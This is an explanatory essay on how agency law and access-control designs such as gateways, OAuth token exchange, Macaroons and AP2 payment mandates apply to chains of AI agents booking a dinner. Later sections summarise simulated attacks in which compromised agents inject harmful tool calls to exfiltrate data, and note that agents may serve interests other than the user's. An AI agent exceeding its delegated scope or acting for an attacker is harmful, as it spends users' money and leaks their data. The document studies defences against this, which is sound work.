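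American courts usually take their definition of agency from § 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, so its rules don't bind anyone until a court adopts them. But DeMott, in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, credits its three Restatements with making the law of different states more alike. (She was the chief drafter of the third.)

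Under § 1.01, agency arises when one person, the principal, shows that she agrees to another person, the agent, acting on her behalf and under her control, and the agent agrees to do so. The relationship is fiduciary, which means the agent owes the principal loyalty in everything connected with the job.

An agency relationship requires all of these elements. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) describes a lawsuit against Priceline, a travel website where customers bid for hotel rooms by naming an area, a star rating, dates and a price. Priceline accepted a bid only if it could get a room for less, and it kept the difference without telling the customer. Customers sued it as a disloyal agent. A federal appeals court threw out the claim in 2013 because the customers hadn't shown that they had any right to control how Priceline got the rooms. Ana has a better case for calling her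 assistant's provider her agent, since she can send new instructions at any time.

An agent can bind the principal only with authority. Under § 2.01, he has actual authority if, when he acts, he reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that she wants him to act that way. If Ana tells her agent on Monday to book a dinner, then mentions on Wednesday that her mother has gone into hospital, he may no longer have authority to pay the deposit, even though she hasn't cancelled anything. DeMott describes the agent as an extension of the principal, one who must read her instructions in light of her present wishes.

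Apparent authority depends on what an outsider believes. If Ana told a restaurant that her planner handles her bookings, the restaurant can rely on that until it has reason to think otherwise, even if she has privately dismissed him.

### An agent's agent

Suppose Ana had hired a human party planner, and the planner paid a freelancer called Rui to find and book the restaurant. Rui would be a legal subagent under § 3.15 of the American Law Institute's rules, because the planner appointed him to do part of what she had agreed to do for Ana, and she is responsible to Ana for his conduct. A florist who sold the planner flowers would not be one, because he sells on his own account and doesn't represent anyone.

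The planner has to answer for Rui because Ana gave the job to her. She chose him and she earns the fee, and if hiring him ended her responsibility, Ana would bear the risk of relying on a man she had never met. Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* bases all of agency law on a similar idea. It compares agency to a technology that lets a person do more than she could alone, and argues that whoever chooses to use it should bear the foreseeable consequences. Dalley is mainly concerned with the principal's position towards outsiders, which here is Ana's, but the argument also fits the planner, who used Rui to do more than she could alone.

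Under Section 3.15, Rui is an agent of both women. As Ana's agent, he owes her loyalty and his booking binds her. The planner must answer for his work, and she has the right to direct it because he is also her agent.

The double relationship also affects what knowledge the law attributes to Ana. DeMott and Tan explain in *An Overview of Agency Doctrine* that the law generally treats a principal as knowing what her agent learns in the course of his duties, at least in her dealings with outsiders. If the restaurant tells Rui that the deposit is non-refundable, Ana may be unable to claim she didn't know, even though the planner's report said only "booked and confirmed". No corresponding rule treats Rui as knowing what Ana knows, so the law won't assume he has heard that the dinner is a surprise.

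The planner can appoint Rui only if the planner has actual or apparent authority to do so. Ana agreed to let the planner represent her, but the appointment gives a third person power over Ana's legal affairs. Permission to arrange a dinner doesn't automatically include permission to give someone else that power.

### A delegate may not delegate

An older Latin maxim, *delegatus non potest delegare* (a delegate may not delegate), states the rule more strongly. The English Court of Appeal explained the maxim's limits in *De Bussche v Alt* (1878). A shipowner wanted to sell a ship in Asia for at least $90,000 and engaged Gilman & Co., a firm in China. With his approval, the firm passed the job to a man in Japan called Alt. Alt couldn't find a buyer at that price, so he bought the ship himself for $90,000 and resold it to a Japanese prince for $160,000.

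The owner sued for the profit. Alt argued partly that he had dealt with Gilman & Co. and had no contract with the owner, but the court made him hand over the money. Lord Justice Thesiger explained that people choose agents because they trust them personally, so a court shouldn't presume that an agent may pass on duties he undertook to perform himself. But sometimes business can't proceed unless the agent appoints someone else. A court can infer permission to do so from the parties' behaviour, the custom of the trade or the nature of the work. An unforeseen emergency can also justify appointing someone. When the agent has permission, the person he appoints can owe duties directly to the principal, as Alt did.

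On this reading, the maxim is a presumption about what the principal agreed to. It also allows helpers who use no judgement. A planner who dictates a letter to a secretary hasn't delegated anything that Ana trusted her in particular to do.

California, where many AI companies have their headquarters, has written the rule into statute. DeMott lists it among seven states that have codified much of their agency law. California's Civil Code allows an agent to delegate in four situations: when the act is purely mechanical, when the agent can't lawfully do it but the other person can, when local usage allows it, or when the principal has specially authorised it. Paying a €600 deposit that somebody else has already agreed might be mechanical, but choosing a restaurant for a woman in a wheelchair is not.

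It is harder to say whether custom now allows an AI assistant to bring in other companies' agents. Developers do it routinely, but Thesiger required a practice that both parties could be presumed to have had in mind. A shipowner with a ship in Japan knew that a firm in China would need somebody there. Ana sees only one assistant and may not know that a second company is involved. Emergencies give little support for the practice either, since an assistant that starts a subagent to save space in its context window is following a default setting. If the restaurant burned down on the afternoon of the party and the assistant couldn't phone other restaurants, hiring a service that could phone them would be much more like the emergency Thesiger described.

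### A legal subagent or a substitute

Thesiger wrote of a "sub-agent" and a "substitute" almost interchangeably. The Indian Contract Act of 1872 separates them. Sections 190 to 193 deal with a legal subagent, who works under the original agent's control. Sections 194 and 195 deal with someone whom the agent, with permission, names to act for the principal directly. Using Ana, the results are:

| How the person came to act | Does he represent Ana? | Who answers to Ana if he is careless? |
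|---|---|---|
| As a legal subagent, properly appointed | Yes | The agent who appointed him |
| As a legal subagent, appointed without permission | No | The agent who appointed him |
| As a substitute, properly named | Yes | The substitute, and the agent only for choosing him carelessly |

Under the Indian statute, a properly appointed legal subagent is also liable to the principal for fraud or deliberate wrongdoing. This liability is narrower than under the American rule, which makes the subagent owe the principal an agent's ordinary duties. English law has moved in a similar direction to the Indian statute. In *Calico Printers' Association v Barclays Bank* (1931), a judge held that permission to use a legal subagent doesn't normally create a contract between the subagent and the principal, who must then seek a remedy from her own agent.

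The Indian Act illustrates substitution with a merchant whose client asks him to buy a ship. The merchant employs a surveyor of good reputation to choose it, and the surveyor carelessly picks an unseaworthy ship, which is lost. The surveyor, not the merchant, is liable to the client.

The first agent's responsibility depends on the job it took on. If the planner promised to get the dinner booked, Rui is helping her keep that promise. If she promised only to find Ana a good booking agent, she has kept her promise once she has chosen one with reasonable care. An AI provider could try to put itself in the second position by stating in its terms that it merely connects users with other companies' agents. A court would still have to decide whether that described what happened, since Ana typed a request for a dinner and got a confirmation, and nobody introduced her to a booking company.

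Portuguese law, which might well govern a dinner in Lisbon, addresses similar questions. Under article 264 of the Civil Code, a representative may appoint a substitute only if the person represented allows it, or if the power to do so follows from the document or relationship that gave the representative his own power. If the person represented allows it, the representative is liable to that person only for choosing the substitute badly or giving bad instructions. The rule on bad instructions would help Ana, since the assistant's brief left out her mother.

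### Cheques that passed through many banks

American courts had to apply these ideas to long chains of agents in the nineteenth century, when people paid with cheques and bills payable in distant towns. The payee's bank would send the cheque or bill to a correspondent bank, which might send it to another, until it reached a bank near the person who owed the money. If one of these banks lost it or missed a deadline, the courts had to decide who bore the loss.

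In *Allen v. Merchants' Bank* (1839), New York's highest court held a bank liable for the neglect of the correspondent bank it had used to collect a customer's bill. The customer had dealt only with the first bank, which had agreed to collect the bill, had chosen the correspondent and could sue it. In the same year, a Massachusetts court reached the opposite result in *Fabens v. Mercantile Bank*. It reasoned that a customer who deposits a bill from another city must know that other banks will handle it, so the first bank has done its duty once it sends the bill to a suitable correspondent with proper instructions.

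The US Supreme Court sided with the New York courts in *Exchange National Bank v. Third National Bank* (1884). A Pittsburgh bank held drafts addressed to the secretary of the Newark Tea Tray Company in that capacity, and sent them to a New York bank for collection. The New York bank passed them to a Newark bank, which let the secretary accept them in his own name, so the company wasn't bound. The Court held the New York bank liable for the Newark bank's mistake. A chain of AI agents could make a similar mistake by passing on the name and the amount but not the role in which the person was supposed to sign.

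Current American law follows Massachusetts. Under § 4-202 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a collecting bank must use ordinary care, which the official commentary extends to choosing and instructing other banks. The bank isn't liable for another bank's neglect, mistakes or insolvency. Section 4-201 makes each collecting bank an agent or "sub-agent" of the cheque's owner until payment is final. A bank can therefore be a subagent even though the bank that chose it isn't responsible for its conduct, contrary to the general rule in § 3.15.

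Under the New York rule, the customer has one bank to sue, and that bank can pursue the next. If a bank further down is insolvent, the bank that chose it bears the loss. Under the Massachusetts rule, a local bank doesn't have to insure every other bank in the country in return for a tiny fee. This works tolerably for cheques because banks are regulated and their endorsements leave a trail on the paper. Ana would be worse off under the Massachusetts rule, because she gets a one-line summary and wouldn't know which company to sue. That is a reason to prefer the New York rule for chains of AI agents, at least until users can trace what went wrong.

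The states disagreed about who should pay for a failure, but nobody in these cases disputed the last bank's right to collect the money. Authority could reach the end of the chain under either rule.

### Does authority survive several handovers?

If the planner may appoint Rui, perhaps Rui may ask his colleague Marta to confirm the table and pay. The case for saying that Marta acts with Ana's authority can be set out like this:

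1. Ana has authorised the planner to arrange the dinner.
2. Each person who appoints another has Ana's permission to do so.
3. When each person acts, she or he reasonably believes that Ana wants it done, and this belief rests on what Ana said, directly or through the others.
4. Each person who appoints another answers to Ana for what that person does.
5. So Marta acts with Ana's authority, and Ana has someone to hold responsible.

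The argument's premises do not limit the number of people, so it also applies to longer chains, provided that the conditions hold at each new link.

The second premise is easy to overlook in a chain. Permission for the planner to appoint Rui does not by itself permit Rui to appoint Marta. Ana probably expects a planner to have staff and suppliers, and that expectation may cover one more layer of helpers, but it is much less plausible that she agreed to any number of strangers.

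The third premise causes more trouble. Suppose the planner tells Rui about the €3,000 limit, but Rui forgets to tell Marta, who agrees to a menu costing €3,600. Marta's belief that Ana wants this is perfectly reasonable given what she has heard. But neither Rui nor the planner could have authorised €3,600, so they had no such authority to pass on. If *A*₀ is the set of acts Ana has permitted, and *A*ₖ is the set permitted by the *k*-th set of instructions, then Marta's actual authority should extend no further than

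*A*₀ ∩ *A*₁ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ,

the acts that every instruction in the chain allows. Marta has seen only *A*ₙ. Whenever somebody leaves out a limit, *A*ₙ grows, and her belief about what she may do grows with it.

It seems right to say that Marta lacked authority but wasn't to blame. One could read § 2.01 more generously to her, since authority under it depends on the agent's reasonable belief, but that belief has to accord with what the principal has communicated. If Rui's silence were enough to give Marta authority, a forgetful middleman could enlarge Ana's permission by leaving out half of it.

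The restaurant will want to know whether Ana owes it €3,600. It can't easily rely on apparent authority, because Ana never told it anything about Marta. DeMott and Tan explain that an agent's own conduct can't create apparent authority unless the principal has put the agent in a special position, for example by making her the only point of contact. Dalley's principle would help the restaurant more if such overspending was a foreseeable result of arranging a dinner through others. The restaurant might also have a stronger claim if Marta had booked in her own name without mentioning Ana. Under § 2.06, a principal who stays hidden can't rely on private instructions that give the agent less authority than an outsider would have expected.

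The fourth premise isn't needed for authority at all, as the bank cases show. It supports only the second half of the conclusion.

### When the agents are programs

The American Law Institute's definitions apply to persons, a term that includes companies. A comment to § 1.04 excludes computer programs and classes them as instruments of the people who use them, even when they malfunction unexpectedly. A program can't own money to pay damages, and it is doubtful whether one can consent or owe loyalty. DeMott and Tan also caution that the legal definition doesn't necessarily cover "instrumentalities referred to as 'agents'" in business and academic writing.

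To apply § 3.15 to Ana's chain, we have to identify the persons who run the programs. If one company runs the assistant, the venue agent and the messaging agent, there are two handovers between agents but no legal subagent, just as there is none when an employee moves a file between three spreadsheets. If three companies run them, the second and third companies might both be legal subagents. The dozens of agents that translated Bun probably added no links to the legal chain.

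A provider may reply, perhaps in its terms, that it only sells Ana software and isn't anyone's agent. But DeMott notes that the label the parties choose doesn't determine whether one is the other's agent. If their agreement otherwise has one side take legally significant action on the other's behalf and under the other's control, a disclaimer won't remove the duty of loyalty. The provider's best argument is probably the one that worked for Priceline, that the user controls what she asks for but has no right to control how the company provides it.

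#### The chain as Ana's tool

It may be simpler to treat all the agents as Ana's tools, like a booking form. Their acts are then hers, and it doesn't matter whether the assistant had permission to appoint the venue agent, since people don't appoint tools.

This simplicity puts Ana at a disadvantage. If Marta is a person who exceeded her authority, Ana may not owe the €3,600. If a messaging program acting as Ana's tool agrees to the same menu, Ana seems to have agreed to it herself, just as if she had typed the wrong number. She might still avoid liability under the rules on mistake, particularly if the restaurant knew or should have known that something was wrong. But her private limit of €3,000 would protect her less than it does in agency law.

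Anyone who treats AI agents as tools must also say whose tools they are, because several parties can direct them at once. Ana writes the request, but her provider writes the assistant's standing instructions, and a booking platform may steer the venue agent towards its partner restaurants. In *De Bussche*, the owner could recover Alt's secret profit because Alt owed him loyalty. A company does not owe Ana loyalty merely because she uses its tool, so to recover the platform's commission on the same basis, she has to show that the company that runs the platform itself acted as her agent.

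#### Statutes on electronic agents

Legislatures have mostly treated programs as tools, even when they call them "agents". The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every US state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond without a person reviewing it. Under § 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing.

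That removes one possible objection to Ana's booking, that no human at either end looked at it, but it doesn't settle whose contract it is. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also recognises contracts made through electronic agents, but only where the program's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. If a messaging company's program books a table on instructions from a booking company's program, someone still has to show why that was Ana's act rather than either company's.

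The United Nations trade law commission's 2024 model law on automated contracting addresses this a little more directly. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes the system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Under an optional article, the other side can't rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known that. A restaurant would therefore have trouble enforcing an order for 2,000 birthday dinners, but a €3,600 menu wouldn't seem odd to anyone.

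#### Using agency law by analogy

Samir Chopra and Laurence White argue in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that the law could treat a program as its user's agent without giving it all the rights of a person. They cite Roman slaves, who could make contracts for their masters although the law didn't regard them as persons. Under this approach, the limits Ana sets would define the program's authority, so the €3,600 menu might not bind her. The restaurant would then have nobody to sue, except perhaps the company that ran the program. If the agent were Marta, a human, the restaurant could sue her for claiming authority she lacked.

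Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses agency law and the economics of delegation mainly to diagnose problems. AI agents, like human ones, may know things the principal doesn't, exercise wide discretion and serve interests other than the principal's. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies, which rely on incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work well for AI agents, which can make many hard-to-interpret decisions very quickly. For example, if an assistant starts twenty subagents in a minute, it is hard for anyone to supervise each appointment.

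Deven Desai and Mark Riedl are less worried in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025). They oppose legal personhood for software and hold people responsible for what their agents do. They also think the way programs interact makes it possible to control them in ways that don't work for human agents. A payment service can reject a request above €3,000, whereas a planner can only tell Rui not to spend more than that. Limits are therefore less likely to get lost along the chain, provided that somebody has built them into the credentials.

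These positions are closer than they seem, because Ana can use agency law as a guide even if every agent in her chain is legally a tool. It supplies a good list of things to check, such as whether the first agent could appoint others and whether a limit reached the last one. The analogy is weakest where the doctrine relies on the agent having something at stake. For example, the law can require an agent to give up a secret profit, which a program can't do.

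### Permission from the user, refusal from the website

Ana's authority lets an agent represent her, but it doesn't oblige anyone to deal with that agent. Even if her authority reaches the last agent in the chain, a restaurant may refuse bookings from software, and a shop may refuse to serve her planner.

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over its Comet browser, which includes an assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Perplexity had ignored Amazon's requests to stop. In March 2026, a federal district court in California barred the assistant from customers' accounts. The court found that access against the website operator's wishes may be unlawful even if the user has given permission, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026). The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals soon put the order on hold, according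 to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

Amazon could point to *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a Ninth Circuit case in which a company used people's Facebook logins with their consent after Facebook had told it to stay away. The court compared the company to a man who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box. If he brings a shotgun to the bank and the bank bans him, the friend's key doesn't entitle him to return. According to Stockopedia, at the hearing in the Perplexity case Judge Eric Tung suggested a similar analogy of a user handing over a key, and another judge asked whether an AI agent ever has intent.

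On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit overturned the ban. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a hacking law from 1986, applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the opinion as calling the assistant "a tool, not a person". The user was therefore the one who accessed Amazon's computers. A parallel claim under California law failed for the same reason. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

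*Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the technical details that mattered to this result. Comet runs on the shopper's computer, which requests the page from Amazon. The assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions about where to click. On the record before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser that fills in an address at checkout, while Amazon argued that it does much more than display pages. The judges held only that receiving screenshots and sending instructions isn't by itself entry to Amazon's servers, without deciding which description was right.

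The court decided that, under this statute, only the user had accessed the website, so it avoided deciding whether a user's permission outweighs a website's refusal. It expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and added in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate its users through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now take action against the users. He also expects courts to look more closely at how AI companies help users, since at some undefined point a provider could become the legally relevant actor.

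On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, with a notice that unauthorised AI agents breach conditions its customers have agreed to. Amazon argues that shopping agents should work openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps should with restaurants.

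The case is still going. At a hearing on 20 November, the district judge suggested that at least one claim, about what Perplexity's employees had done, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December, the judge dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The ruling is not a finding that Perplexity broke the law.

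Ana's permission helps somewhat when a website refuses access, but mainly if the visit comes from her own device. Her messaging agent runs on another company's servers, two handovers away from her. If the agent logs in to a restaurant's booking site from those servers after the restaurant has told the company to stay out, the company looks less like the maker of Ana's browser and more like a man who uses a borrowed key to enter a building after the owner has forbidden it.

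## How software passes permission down the chain

Agency law mostly determines after the fact whether somebody had permission. Software can check beforehand, because every payment and message goes through a program that can refuse it. Ana isn't watching her agents, and she would rather have a bad payment refused than sue over it later. But the check helps her only if the program checks each request against what she allowed, and a program can easily check it against something else.

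### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that translates other programs) on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. Customers could name a file for its debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The customer had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the file. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its own permission on behalf of someone who lacks it.

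In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents bring this problem back. The user who makes the request, the agent that chooses the action, the program that holds the credential and the service that receives the call may all be different. The system therefore has to check whether the right person authorised this particular action, not just whether the agent holds a credential.

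Ana's messaging agent is a confused deputy when it writes to her mother. It has permission to open her whole contact list, so a system that checks only for that permission lets the message through.

### Permissions that can only shrink

One remedy is to give each agent no more permission than the agent that briefed it. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, works this out formally. A scope has four parts: the resources an agent may use, the types of action it may take, the classes of data it may handle, and the pairs of actions that nobody may combine. Every role, such as finding venues, has a scope of its own. If *p*₀ is Ana and *p*ᵢ is the *i*-th agent after her, that agent's scope is

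*S*(*p*ᵢ) = *S*(*p*ᵢ₋₁) ⊓ *S*_role(*p*ᵢ).

The ⊓ operation keeps the resources, actions and data classes that both scopes allow, and combines their lists of prohibited pairs. A gateway outside the language models computes this, and every tool call must pass through it, so an agent can't widen its scope by anything it writes. The gateway refuses any call that it can't confirm is permitted.

For types of action, the dinner might work out like this:

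| | Its role allows | It may |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | | search, read her calendar, message, book, pay |
| Assistant | search, read calendars, edit files, message, book, pay | search, read her calendar, message, book, pay |
| Venue agent | search, message, book, pay | search, message, book, pay |
| Messaging agent | message, pay, post online | message, pay |
| Payment tool | pay, set up subscriptions | pay |

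The assistant can't edit Ana's files, because she didn't allow that for this task. The messaging agent can't post online, although its role includes posting.

The set of resources an agent may use narrows in the same way. Suppose Ana's scope includes all her contacts except her mother. The messaging agent's role covers any contact, but it can message only those that both scopes allow, which excludes her mother. The gateway therefore refuses the message to her, even though no brief mentioned the surprise. The prohibition was lost from the briefs at the first handover, but it still reached the last agent as a limit on its authority.

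Marta's actual authority under agency law was limited in the same way, but she had heard only Rui's instructions, while the gateway has every scope in the chain.

Under this rule, an agent can't pass on a permission it lacks, so agents near the top of the chain may need permissions they never use themselves. The venue agent never pays anyone, but it has to be allowed to pay so that the messaging agent can pay the deposit. The rule also guarantees only that scopes don't widen, so if a designer gives every role every permission, the last agent can do everything Ana allowed the first one to do.

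Muruaga adds six ceilings that no agent can raise during a session. They cover the depth of delegation, irreversible acts, computing cost, the sensitivity of data, combinations across domains, and the "blast radius", which is the damage an agent could do. If the depth limit is three, the chain can get from Ana to the messaging agent, but the messaging agent can't delegate to a fourth agent. Ana might also allow 20 irreversible acts, enough for 18 messages to guests, one confirmation and one deposit. If the venue agent has already used one on a holding fee, the messaging agent starts with 19 and would have to ask for more or leave a guest out.

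The people who run the system give each resource a blast-radius number from 0 to 1. An agent can use a resource only if it is in scope and its number is no larger than what is left of the allowance. If the allowance is 0.6 and earlier agents have used 0.2, only 0.4 is left, so the messaging agent can't use Ana's card, which counts as 0.5, even though the card is still in its scope. Since scopes and remaining allowances can only shrink along the chain, the resources each agent can reach are a subset of its delegator's. This is the paper's main theorem about delegation, and it holds for a chain of any length.

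In real systems, one agent may also delegate to several others. If two venue agents each try to pay a deposit, a shared count that allows only one payment will block the second. Surapani and colleagues say that limiting the combined effect of permitted actions is one of the main unsolved problems.

In tests on 99 delegation chains with two to eight handovers, the gateway gave the expected result every time. Muruaga also simulated agents controlled by an attacker, by inserting a harmful tool call after the first legitimate one. Attempts to send data to outsiders succeeded in 75% to 100% of cases without the gateway, depending on the setting, and in none with it. But with the gateway, agents completed the user's own task less often, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated human could approve sensitive actions and by 13.9 when nobody could. All of these tests used synthetic tasks, so they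 don't show how often the gateway would interfere with an ordinary dinner booking.

Nothing described so far enforces Ana's €3,000 limit. The cost ceiling applies only to computing, and the gateway checks the type of action an agent takes, not details such as the amount of a payment. Muruaga leaves those details to other software.

### A credential that records the chain

A gateway can track scopes inside one system, but Ana's agents may belong to three companies, and a restaurant's booking site has never dealt with any of them. The agents then have to pass her permission along in a credential that outsiders can check.

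Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to her account with a token instead of her password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, specifies how a program can trade one token for another that suits the next service. The new token can express either impersonation or delegation. In impersonation, the service can't tell the program from the user. In delegation, the program keeps its own identity, and the token shows that it is acting for her.

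A delegation token has an "act" claim, short for "actor". The messaging agent's token might include these lines:

```
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "message pay",
  "act": {
    "sub": "messaging-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "venue-agent",
      "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
    }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the one using the token now, and the innermost is the earliest. Anybody who reads the token can see which agents the request came through. But when the booking site decides whether to grant access, the standard lets it consider only the current actor and the token's main claims, such as Ana's identity and the scope.

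Another claim, "may_act", names a party allowed to act for Ana. The server that issues tokens can check this claim before giving the venue agent its own token. This check is close to the question in agency law of whether the principal agreed to the appointment of a legal subagent.

The "act" claim doesn't narrow permissions. The standard allows a new token to have a narrower scope than the old one but doesn't require it. The exchange also creates no lasting link between the two tokens, so if Ana withdraws her assistant's permission, the messaging agent's token may keep working until it expires. Short lifetimes reduce this problem, and the standard's example uses a token that lasts one minute.

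Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) say the standard also lacks common rules for preserving and checking the whole path over several exchanges. Their draft, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, proposes six ways to do this but is not yet a standard.

Macaroons are tokens that build the shrinking into the credential itself. The issuer starts with a secret key *k* and a token *t*, and uses a one-way function *H* to compute a code:

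*c*₀ = *H*(*k*, *t*), *c*₁ = *H*(*c*₀, condition 1), *c*₂ = *H*(*c*₁, condition 2), and so on.

Suppose the venue agent holds a token with the code *c*₀ and wants to add the condition "one payment only". It computes a new code, *c*₁, from *c*₀ and the condition, then passes on the token, the condition and *c*₁, but not *c*₀. The messaging agent can add further conditions in the same way. It can't remove the venue agent's condition, because it would need *c*₀, which it can't work out from *c*₁. The issuer has the key, so it can repeat the calculation and check the result.

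No agent has to contact the issuer to narrow a Macaroon, whereas an OAuth token needs a new exchange. But Kolhe (2026), in *Control the Chain, Secure the System*, reports that no major identity provider supports Macaroons natively. (Kolhe works for one of them, Okta.)

With either kind of token, a person or program still has to choose the original scope. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that in some systems a language model chooses it by matching permissions to the task. Cryptography then stops later agents from widening the scope, but it can't correct one that was too wide to begin with.

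### What Ana signs before a payment

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, deals with the details of a purchase. Google, which helped develop it, announced in *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that it was giving the protocol to the alliance, an industry body that sets standards for online identity. Existing payment systems assume that a human is present at the checkout, according to Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer. When no human is there, AP2 is meant to provide evidence of what the user approved.

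AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses signed documents called mandates. A checkout mandate shows the restaurant what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the card provider and the payment processor that the agent may pay for it. If Ana is available, she looks at the final bill and signs both. If she is at work, the process has more steps:

1. Ana signs "open" mandates in advance. They contain her conditions, such as the date and a maximum of €3,000, along with a cryptographic key that identifies her agent.
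2. The agent finds a dinner, and the restaurant signs the bill.
3. The agent signs "closed" mandates for exactly that bill.
4. The restaurant checks the bill against each of Ana's conditions for the purchase, and the card provider checks her conditions for the payment.
5. If everything matches, the payment goes through, and the agent gets signed receipts.

Ordinary code has to do the checking, and Ana has to sign on a screen that no language model controls, so her limit doesn't depend on whether anyone copied it into a brief.

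This works for one shopping agent. Version 0.2 mentions that an agent might pass its mandates to another agent, but leaves this outside the specification. If Ana's mandates contain her assistant's key, the messaging agent can't sign for the bill and would have to send it back up the chain for the assistant to sign. That may be good, since the assistant is the only agent that has seen Ana's whole request.

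### A flight of stairs and a bill for €3,050

One of AP2's principles is "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action." Here "intent" has to mean what Ana signed, which is only part of what she intends.

Suppose the venue agent finds a restaurant in Lisbon with 20 seats on the right date and a bill of €2,900, but it is up a flight of stairs and Ana's mother can't get to the table. The agents may book restaurants and pay deposits, so the gateway still lets the booking through. The tokens are valid and the bill meets every condition in the mandates.

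Suppose another restaurant has a lift, a quiet room and toilets on the same floor, but charges €3,050. Ana would gladly pay the extra €50. The restaurant's software compares the bill with her limit and has to reject it.

The credentials permit the restaurant with stairs, which Ana wouldn't want, but don't permit the €3,050 dinner, which she would welcome. A rule that only shrinks permissions can't add bookings such as the dinner, and each handover can remove others she would welcome as well as ones she wouldn't. Narrowing the permissions at each step of a longer chain therefore doesn't necessarily bring them closer to what Ana wants.

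The €3,050 bill is the easier problem, because the refusal gives the agents a reason to ask Ana. Zhou and Zhang distinguish a grant, which gives an agent part of the user's authority, from an approval, which is an explicit confirmation that can extend the grant. In Muruaga's system, an approval for a high-impact action works once and only for that action with the same details. Ana could approve this bill without permitting any other dinner at that price. Raising her limit to €3,100 in advance would have permitted every dinner up to that amount, including some she wouldn't think worth it.

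The restaurant with stairs doesn't trigger a refusal, so nobody asks her anything. She could try to make step-free access a condition of the mandate. AP2 allows new kinds of conditions if somebody defines the data they use and the procedure for checking them. But if restaurant records only cover access at the entrance, the restaurant with the downstairs toilets would still pass. A credential can enforce only the conditions that somebody thought of and that can be checked against the available data.

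Zhou and Zhang remark that completing a task doesn't prove an agent stayed within its authority. The restaurant with stairs is the reverse case, in which every agent stays within its authority and the task still fails.

### Putting the purpose in the credential

Some researchers want the credential to include the purpose too. In Muruaga's system, the person who starts the session declares an intent, which contains a sentence stating the objective, lists of permitted resources and actions, and any explicit prohibitions. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) likens delegation to a contract that sets out constraints and purposes. Its example constraints are ones a program can test, such as expiry after ten seconds or use only inside a company's network.

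In Muruaga's simulated attacks, the declared intent cut successful attempts to destroy data from 38.6% to 4.0%, and attempts to change things such as calendar entries from 90.5% to 12.1%. The reduction comes from the lists, since Muruaga gives a rule for matching an action against each list but none for matching it against the sentence. Of the 18 harmful actions that still got through, 14 were of the same type as something the task required, just as booking a restaurant with stairs is the same type of action as booking one without.

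The sentence stating Ana's purpose can't authorize the €3,050 bill either. Muruaga proves that the declared intent never permits a resource or a type of action that the scope doesn't already allow, so no wording of that sentence can raise her limit.

The declaration can loosen one kind of restriction, though. To protect private information, a provider might prohibit reading a calendar and messaging outsiders in the same session. Ana's dinner needs both. If her declared intent expressly authorises both actions, the ban on combining them no longer applies. Once the session begins, no agent can change this exception, but it makes the wording of the declaration important. Ana won't write lists of resources herself. If a model derives them from her request, that is another handover, and the model could leave out her mother at that step as easily as in a brief.

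A language model could also read the objective and judge each action by it. Zhou and Zhang describe Task Shield, a system that checks whether an action contributes to the user's task. They regard this check as a test of relevance rather than a source of permission. If the objective mentioned a wheelchair, such a check might well flag the stairs. It might also miss them, because it relies on a model's judgement, which can't be formally proven correct.

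The case for including the sentence as information is stronger. A signed text reaches every agent unchanged, so if the agents can read it, it would connect each of them to Ana's original request. Ana would lose as much privacy as she does when a designer puts her request in every brief, whereas AP2 shows each party only the conditions it needs to check.

### What developers tell the models

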